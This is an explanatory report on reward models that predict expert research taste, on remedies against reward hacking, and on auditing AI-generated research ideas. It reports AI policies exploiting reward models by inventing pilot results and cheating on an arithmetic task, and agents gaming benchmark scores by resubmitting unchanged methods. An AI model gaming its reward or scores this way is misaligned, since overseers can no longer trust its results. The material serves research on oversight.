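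Training several full copies of a reward model also takes a lot of compute. Designs that need less share one language model and train several output layers or several sets of LoRA weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work that found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers.

### Scoring ideas pessimistically

The variance penalty is a form of pessimism, which scores an idea by a cautious estimate of its value instead of the most likely one:

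pessimistic score = predicted score − λ × uncertainty

Such an estimate is called a lower confidence bound. Suppose an unusual idea has a predicted score of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and a familiar one has a predicted score of 2.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The unusual idea ranks higher on predicted score alone. If λ is 1, they tie at 2.0, and with any larger λ the familiar idea ranks higher.

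The uncertainty does not have to come from an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with several other methods, including a Bayesian output layer, which estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. For a proposal with a single feature of size x, the uncertainty is:

uncertainty = |x| / √(c + Σd²)

Here d is the difference in that feature between the two proposals in a rated pair, the sum covers all the pairs, and c is a constant. If c and x are both 1, the uncertainty is 0.32 when nine rated pairs differ by one unit in this feature, and 1 when no pair differs in it. The method can therefore flag an unfamiliar feature that an ensemble's members all overrate. But a language model represents each proposal with hundreds or thousands of features. Fifty pairs would leave most combinations untested, so nearly every new proposal would look uncertain.

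No method in *RewardUQ* was best in every test. The choice of starting model mattered more, and several methods improved considerably when they started from an existing reward model instead of a general language model. The smallest training set had about 62,000 pairs, so these results may not apply to small sets of expert ratings. The study also did not test whether the uncertainty estimates prevent over-optimisation. Bao and colleagues' tests suggest that existing reward models may be a poor guide to research taste.

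Two other recent papers come closer to the case of few ratings. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows it using a few examples in its prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains policies with uncertainty estimates that can come from ensembles or from prompted language models. A group with very few ratings could use prompted language models for these estimates without training any reward models.

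Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without new labels. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers. The network predicts these features less accurately on unusual answers, so its error serves as the uncertainty estimate. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. When uncertain answers were penalised, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

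Pessimism could be a poor fit for research ideas, because the least unusual proposal may just be one that many people have already thought of. In mathematics, the least unusual answer is often right. In the same experiment, picking that answer without using the reward model's score gave 80.3% on the mathematics problems, almost as good as the combined score. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, this method gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

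The size of λ therefore matters a good deal, and choosing it well takes evidence. Yu and colleagues were able to compare settings by checking answers to mathematics problems. For research ideas, a group would need to hold back some ratings of both familiar and unusual proposals from training. If the researcher has time to read five of the 80 proposals, she could choose three or four by their pessimistic scores and the rest from proposals with high predicted scores and high uncertainty. This would include some unusual ideas without letting them fill the list.

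### Editing out a known flaw

If a group knows what its reward model overrates, it can try to remove that flaw directly. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, do this by editing the output layer, also called the reward head. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, and the reward head multiplies them by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results to get the score. HARVE changes only w:

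1. Collect matched pairs of good and flawed answers, where the flawed answer has a known problem such as fake authority.
2. Keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed answer.
3. Average the difference in h between the flawed and good answers, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction for each kind of flaw.
4. Find P, the matrix that picks out the part of any list of numbers lying along these directions.
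5. Replace w with w − αPw. An α of 1 removes that part of the weights completely, and a larger α reverses it.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, detail and claimed results, with weights of 2 and 1. If flawed answers differ from good ones only in claimed results, an α of 1 changes the weights to 2 and 0, and false claims no longer raise the score. But if the flawed answers are also more detailed, with a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the new weights are 0.8 and −0.6. Claimed results now lower the score, but detail also raises it much less than before, even though the expert may have valued detail for good reason.

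Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw, mostly from law and policy. On the targeted flaws, editing raised the share of pairs in which the models preferred the good answer by an average of 21.1 percentage points. That was 13.7 points more than the better of two methods that retrained the models on the same examples. The paper reports that performance on the other flaws also improved for all eight models, but its detailed results show a rise for five and a fall of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three.

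The method needs few examples. The team used about 20 pairs for each kind of flaw to find the directions, plus a smaller set to choose α. A language model wrote the flawed answers by altering good ones, and law students supervised by attorneys checked them. For research ideas, a group could take proposals its experts had rated highly and have a language model add an invented pilot result to each. The altered versions would be worse by design, so nobody would have to rate them.

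However, the group has to think of the flaw first and needs access to the reward model's weights, which rules out closed models and prompted judges that give no separate numerical score. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited reward models for best-of-N or reinforcement learning, so a policy might instead exploit a different flaw that the edit did not cover.

### Adding human examples

Examples of human work can show what normal outputs look like without anyone rating them. Damani and colleagues train a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person wrote an output. They then multiply the two signals:

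reward = task reward × probability that a person wrote it

The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, which makes the method partly self-correcting. An ideal discriminator would compare how common a feature is in the two sources:

probability of human origin = human share / (human share + policy share)

If a kind of false claim appears in 1% of human examples and 1% of the policy's outputs, a text containing it, drawn from an equal mix of the two, has a 50% probability of being a human example. If the policy starts making the claim in 40% of its outputs, that probability falls to 2.4%, and the claim loses most of its reward.

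In the arithmetic task, cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell to about 1% by the end, compared with more than 96% when the team relied on KL penalties. The share of problems the policy truly solved rose from 20% to 60%. The method worked even though 10% of the examples contained cheating. The examples here came from another language model, not from people.

In a second experiment, the policy wrote stories and a language model judged whether each was better than a human one. Training with the discriminator raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the first judge's preferences alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

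The discriminator needs a lot of data, though. Damani and colleagues used between 15,000 and 25,000 examples per task and report that training can be unstable. When given full stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, so the team gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

Papers are the obvious source of that many research ideas, but they describe finished work. A discriminator trained on them might lead the policy to claim results, as Kale and colleagues' policy did after imitating ideas from papers. Real proposals would be better, but it is much harder to find that many. The group would also have to decide which features to compare. Matching the structure of human proposals could discourage obvious exploits, but matching their content would push the policy towards ideas people already have.

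### Comparing the remedies

Most of these methods can work together. For example, a group could combine an ensemble with a small KL penalty, as Coste and colleagues did, and add checks from outside the ratings, such as TIGER's quality judge. The table lists what each one requires and where it fails:

| Remedy | What it needs | Measured effect | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or budget | No extra ratings, but some evidence for choosing β | Prevented over-optimisation at β = 0.2, with a significant loss of gold reward (Coste and colleagues) | Flaws the policy can reach with little divergence |
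| Early stopping | About 194 comparisons to tell a 60% win rate from 50% | Caught 99% of bad runs in a simulation (EvalStop) | Flaws the evaluator does not notice |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, ideally with different pretraining | Won 90% of comparisons, against 85.3% for single models (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Errors that all the models share |
| Pessimistic scoring | An estimate of uncertainty and a suitable λ | 81.1% correct at best-of-512, against 71.5% without it (Yu and colleagues) | Flaws that look familiar; it also rejects good unusual ideas |
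| Reward-head editing | About 20 matched pairs per flaw and access to the weights | 21.1 points better on targeted flaws (Liu and colleagues) | Flaws nobody has thought of |
| Human examples | 15,000 to 25,000 examples | About 1% cheating, against more than 96% with KL penalties (Damani and colleagues) | Flaws that are common in the examples |

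## Using predicted preferences to oversee AI-generated research ideas

A supervisor with 100 AI-generated ideas and one hour to read can use a taste model to pick the most promising ones, or to find those where a human opinion would make the most difference. She can also use a set of expert preferences to test whether a new AI model judges research better than the last one.

Baig and colleagues argue that models that predicted expert judgments well could stand in for researchers' feedback and speed up substantial parts of AI safety research. Their best model scored 60% on TASTE, against 77% for people, so current models are not ready to replace that feedback. They can still help if an expert makes the final decision.

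### Ranking ideas so that experts read the best

Suppose the supervisor keeps the 10 ideas with the highest predicted scores out of 100. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean (the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, 0.175, divided by the share kept, 0.1). The average gain in actual quality is ρ × 1.75, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual quality. That is about 1.3 standard deviations for a predictor with 77% pair accuracy and 0.5 for one with 60%.

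| Pair accuracy | ρ | Average quality of the ten | How many of the true top ten she sees | Best idea she finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.75 | 10 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that she recognises the best of the ten once she has read them. Her reading makes up for much of the predictor's weakness. If she accepted the 60% predictor's top idea, the gain would be only 0.8, but by reading its top ten she can expect to find an idea at 2.0. Reading all 100 would raise that to 2.5, but would take ten hours instead of one at TASTE's pace of six minutes each. She misses good ideas by reading only ten, since even the 77% predictor leaves out about half of the true top ten.

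These figures flatter the predictor, because the accuracies come from TASTE, whose pairs Baig and colleagues chose to be clear. A confident rater had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, while many of the 100 ideas will be nearly equal. For pairs with a true gap of g standard deviations, the same normal model gives:

accuracy = Φ(ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. TASTE's overall scores have a standard deviation of about 0.94 points, so a two-point gap gives a g of about 2.1. An accuracy of 77% on such pairs implies a ρ of 0.44, and 60% implies 0.17. The average gains then fall from 1.3 to about 0.8 and from 0.5 to about 0.3. Errors in TASTE's labels would make these lower estimates too low, so the true gains may lie between the two sets of figures. Models also did no better than chance on most of TASTE's same-question pairs,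 which most closely match the task of choosing among 100 answers to one question.

People can also choose a poor shortlist. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues ran a small blind trial, which they describe as anecdotal. One team member read 40 proposals generated by an earlier system and picked three, which two colleagues narrowed to two. The team adjusted the format and entered both in the first selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program, against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The people choosing did not know or notice that a language model had written the two proposals.

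One proposal, about attacks on systems that monitor AI agents through summaries, ranked 37th out of 74, and the other, about making a model's written reasoning more faithful, ranked last. Baig and colleagues conclude, partly from other feedback and ratings, that generating proposals and having people select among them can produce some that researchers consider comparable to human ones after reading for up to 30 minutes. They attribute this partly to the quality of the ideas and partly to the limits of a quick review. Two proposals are very little evidence either way. But one researcher had picked the last-placed proposal as one of the best three out of 40, and two colleagues then kept it in the final two, which fits the low agreement rates found elsewhere.

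The projects on a shortlist can also all fail together. If ten projects each have a 30% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that they all fail is about 3%. If all ten instead rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 60% chance of success if it is, each project still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that they all fail is about 50%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for bodies of evidence. Papers by AI agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share mistakes, so ten reassuring papers may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A taste model that gives high scores to one kind of idea could fill a shortlist with it, so the supervisor should check the ten projects for shared assumptions before funding them all.

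### Sending uncertain and contested ideas to people

Reading the top ten is not always the best use of an hour. Suppose the group will pursue any idea that deserves a score of at least 3.0, and the predictor gives these estimates:

| Idea | Predicted score | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Chance of deserving 3.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 0.3 | 99.9% |
| B | 2.8 | 1.0 | 42% |
| C | 1.5 | 0.3 | almost 0% |

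An expert opinion on B is the most likely to change the decision. Pessimistic scoring would reject B because its score is uncertain, while escalation would have an expert spend a few minutes judging whether it is any good. Unusual ideas therefore get expert review, provided there are not too many of them.

A predicted preference of 50% can mean that the predictor has too little information, or that experts disagree. If the predictor lacks information, one reader who knows the speciality may settle the question. If experts have different priorities, one expert's answer only reflects their own, so it is better to ask two people who are likely to differ and keep both answers. A group with a separate reward model for each researcher can look for ideas that one model scores highly and another does not, although TIGER's two human-trained models were similar enough that such ideas might be rare.

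Baig and colleagues did not test escalation, but they did compare model accuracy on consensus and contested pairs. Fable 5 was right on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other raters agreed with the label, and on 56% of the 16 where most disagreed. Kimi K3 scored 57% and 56%. With so few contested pairs, these differences could be chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model is less confident about the pairs it gets wrong, which escalation depends on. A group can check this on old ratings that the predictor has not seen, by comparing its accuracy on the more confident half of its predictions with its accuracy on the less confident half. If there is no difference, choosing ideas for review by the predictor's confidence is no better than choosing them at random.

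Escalating uncertain predictions to a person does not catch consistent errors. A predictor that overrates every proposal with invented pilot results will do so confidently, so none of those proposals will be escalated.

### Testing whether a model's judgment has improved

Baig and colleagues think the most immediate use for TASTE is as a held-out evaluation, a test that developers keep out of training. A developer trying to improve a model's research judgment can compare its accuracy on TASTE before and after. The benchmark is available to AI safety researchers only on request, which should help keep its answers out of training data.

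Small improvements will be hard to detect. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% by correcting its answers on 20% of all pairs and introducing errors on another 10%. Detecting this improvement with 80% probability takes about 230 independent pairs. With 92 pairs, the probability is about 40%, and it is lower in practice because TASTE's pairs share proposals.

Using the same test pairs repeatedly to choose between models also inflates the reported score. If ten versions of a model are all truly 60% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 68% on 92 pairs. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score will be reporting an eight-point gain that is due to chance. Because those pairs were used to select the model, new pairs are needed to confirm the result.

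### Can the proxy that trained the generator also audit it?

If the group trains a policy against a taste model, that model's scores become an unreliable way to decide which of the policy's ideas deserve attention, though reusing them would be convenient. Training makes the policy produce whatever the taste model overrates. The policy's ideas then score highly whether or not they are good, and the group cannot detect the taste model's mistakes from its scores alone.

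Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the same argument about human reviewers. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people do not notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases, so agreement between those agents is weak evidence that they are right.

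The objection is strongest when the taste model's errors are consistent. Suppose that after training, 40% of a policy's ideas contain an invented pilot result, and the taste model scores all of these above every honest idea. If the supervisor uses the model to pick ten ideas out of 100, all ten will contain invented results. Choosing at random would have given her about six honest ideas.

The case for a fresh judge is weaker when errors are random. Suppose the proxy with 77% accuracy gives the top idea out of 80 a score of 2.43. The idea's true quality averages 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so it is probably good. Scoring it again with the same proxy would add no information. A second proxy with the same accuracy but independent errors would reduce the standard deviation to 0.53. It would also score the idea lower, at 1.37 on average, because the first score was partly luck. A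 lower score from a fresh judge is therefore normal and does not prove that the policy has exploited a flaw.

Low scores from the training proxy can still be useful, since they may show that the policy has started writing nonsense or has failed on some kinds of request. But high scores, which an auditor would want to rely on, lose their value as evidence.

### A workable separation

Groups could adapt the design of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce measurable safety problems such as deception. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks and tried to raise them. The team kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. For the final test, the team used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed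 to provoke bad behaviour, and did not use the results to select methods. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not generalise.

| Purpose | Chen and colleagues | A group generating research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the generator | Three to five visible benchmarks | The training proxy |
| Choosing between versions | A hidden benchmark | A separate auditing proxy and some held-back ratings |
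| Final test | Petri | New expert ratings that have not influenced any choice |

The group has to divide its expert ratings before it trains anything, and should divide them by research question because pairs that share a proposal are not independent. The auditing proxy should start from a different language model and, if there are enough experts, be trained on different experts' ratings, so that the two proxies share fewer errors.

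An auditor can also have information that the generator lacks. When Baig and colleagues prepared TASTE's proposals, the generator was given summaries of only two human-written proposals, both about other questions. A language model then compared each new proposal with all 93 human ones and scored its quality by how closely it resembled the nearest match. The generator could not earn a high score by copying, because it did not have the matching proposal. This method made the proposals better in the team's opinion but less novel relative to the human work, so it would be a poor way to find unusual ideas.

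The two proxies can't reveal what they both miss, so people need to read some of the rejected ideas too. In the example with 100 ideas, the supervisor could add ten randomly chosen rejects to the ten shortlisted ideas. A colleague could shuffle all 20 before she rates them, since knowing which ones the predictor preferred might influence her.

This doubles her reading to two hours, but it measures the predictor directly. With a 77% predictor, the shortlist should be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the rejects, and with a 60% predictor about 0.6. One batch gives a margin of error of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so two or three batches should distinguish the two predictors. If the rejects are as good as the shortlist, the ranking is not helping. The rejects she likes are also worth studying, since they may share a feature that the training ratings lacked.

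Once the group retrains either proxy on these ratings, the ratings can no longer serve as a final test, so each round needs some new ones. If the group has only 200 ratings in total, setting aside 50 for testing will make the proxy noticeably worse. In that case, it may be better to use the predictor only to rank ideas that an expert will read, and not to train a generator.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

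All of this treats the expert's opinion as the goal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such opinions hold up once somebody does the research. They took ideas about prompting language models from their earlier study, in which experts had rated AI-generated ideas above human ones. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen received an idea written by a human expert and 24 received one written by the AI agent, without being told which. They had three months to carry out the project and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from,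 and each project received four or five reviews.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 | 5.78 to 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 | 5.65 to 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 | 6.00 to 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 | 5.38 to 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their earlier advantage than that they were worse than the human ones.

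The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work. One wrote that it would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Nearly all the reviewers who saw the results discussed whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

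Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model instead of native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of change to six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

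The most important question for a taste model is whether the ideas that experts liked best turned out best. There was little sign that they did. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.3 to 0.6 for human ideas and −0.5 to 0.3 for AI ideas. Noise in the original ratings would also hide part of any real relationship. If their reliability is around 0.4, as the earlier estimate for novelty suggests, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.64.

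The consequences for the shortlist could be severe. If predictions are related to outcomes only through the expert's opinion, the correlations multiply:

gain in outcome = (correlation of prediction with opinion) × (correlation of opinion with outcome) × 1.75

If a taste model predicts expert preferences with 77% accuracy, keeping its top 10 of 100 ideas raises average expert opinion by 1.3 standard deviations. The gain in outcome is only 0.2 standard deviations if opinion and outcome have a correlation of 0.16, and about 0.7 if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has measured this correlation precisely enough to choose between these figures, and improving the taste model would not make that measurement more precise.

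Newer models may write ideas that hold up better, and ideas about prompting may be easier to oversell than other kinds. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of past projects, then using them to filter ideas and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. This would bring the proxy closer to what matters. But if one model did both jobs, its errors would go unnoticed, as a taste model's would, so the group would still need a separate auditor.

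### Critiques instead of scores

A supervisor cannot tell from a predicted score of 3.8 what to check. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the literature and writes a critique, with citations, covering two questions.

The first is whether the methods are sound. A language model lists the methods in the proposal, searches a database of passages from research papers for similar uses of each one, and summarises what those papers did and found. It then writes up the evidence for and against each method and suggests improvements.

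The second is what the idea would contribute. The model identifies which parts of the idea are presented as new, such as its data or evaluation method, and collects related papers. It compares the idea with each paper on each of these points, then describes where the idea goes further and where it does not.

To test ScholarEval, Moussa and colleagues reconstructed 117 ideas from papers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. They turned the original reviewers' comments into 1,076 points, which experts in each field checked. A language model then scored how well each critique covered each point, from 1 to 5. ScholarEval running on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 2.77, compared with 2.18 for Claude 4 Sonnet alone and 2.28 for OpenAI's Deep Research. A score of 2.77 out of 5 means that ScholarEval's critiques still missed much of what the reviewers had noticed.

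In a blind study, 18 experts submitted their own ideas and rated the feedback they got from one of two systems, ScholarEval or Deep Research. Across 46 evaluations, they rated ScholarEval's usefulness at 7.8 out of 10 on average and Deep Research's at 6.6. ScholarEval's feedback contained an average of 2.7 citations they would use in their research, compared with 1.1 for Deep Research. This study is better evidence than the paper's automatic comparisons of depth and actionability, in which Claude 4 Sonnet judged critiques it had helped to write.

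Raters could learn from critiques of this kind about earlier work they do not know. A search could also expose an old idea under a new name, or a false claim that nobody has studied a question. It would not show whether a pilot experiment took place. Moussa and colleagues also warn that the system may misjudge a method not yet shown to work in the literature, which could count against the most original ideas.

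An evaluation can take 12 minutes and cost up to $3. Critiquing all 100 ideas would cost up to $300 and leave the supervisor with 100 critiques to read, so it makes more sense to run the system only on the shortlist and the random rejects, and to use its citations as a list of things to check. Nobody has tested whether critiques predict which projects succeed.

### When a group can measure the results

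For some research, testing an idea takes fewer resources than asking whether experts like it. Chen and colleagues ran their agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, on ten safety failures that already have public benchmarks. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The team rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

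After about 44 to 221 attempts per failure, the best methods had closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and the highest was for reward hacking. The methods chosen on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At that rate, six minutes of expert reading costs $15.

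The study also tested whether the agents needed human ideas. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. They then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

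This is evidence against spending expert time on initial ideas when a quick and reliable test exists. It does not show that expert judgment is unnecessary, because people chose the failures, approved the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The agents could also drop a human idea after a fair try, so a poor idea did little harm and a good one may have saved only a few hours.

Even here, some agents exploited the measurements, and the team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation, which amounts to best-of-N selection on noise.

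Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research has no such test. Researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous AI system to find out whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge how much a safer experiment reveals. Bowkis and colleagues say human judgment is systematically flawed both on this task and on choosing between research directions. If they are right, a taste model trained on expert preferences would reproduce the flaws, and more ratings would not remove them. They argue this without measuring how common such errors are, and they acknowledge that many of the mistakes current models make are relatively easy to catch.

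The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he accepts that some alignment research may be especially hard to judge. In response to this kind of argument, Bowkis and colleagues argue that science corrects its mistakes through repeated testing, but in alignment a mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead to its deployment before anyone finds the error.

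The disagreement matters less for early-stage ideas than for final safety decisions. A group that picks a poor idea from a shortlist usually loses a few months, and the experiment may reveal the mistake. Picking a poor new safety measure does more damage, because later research may optimise against it and inherit its flaws. A supervisor could therefore let a taste model filter ordinary experiments but have experts read every proposal for a new safety measure.

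Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing judgment against results instead of opinions. Researchers could choose projects that finished after a taste model's training data ends, so that the data doesn't include the outcomes. They could then give the model the original proposals and check whether its top choices were the ones that worked. They could also ask experts who had not seen the results to rank the same proposals, which would show how much of any failure comes from the model and how much from the preferences it learned.
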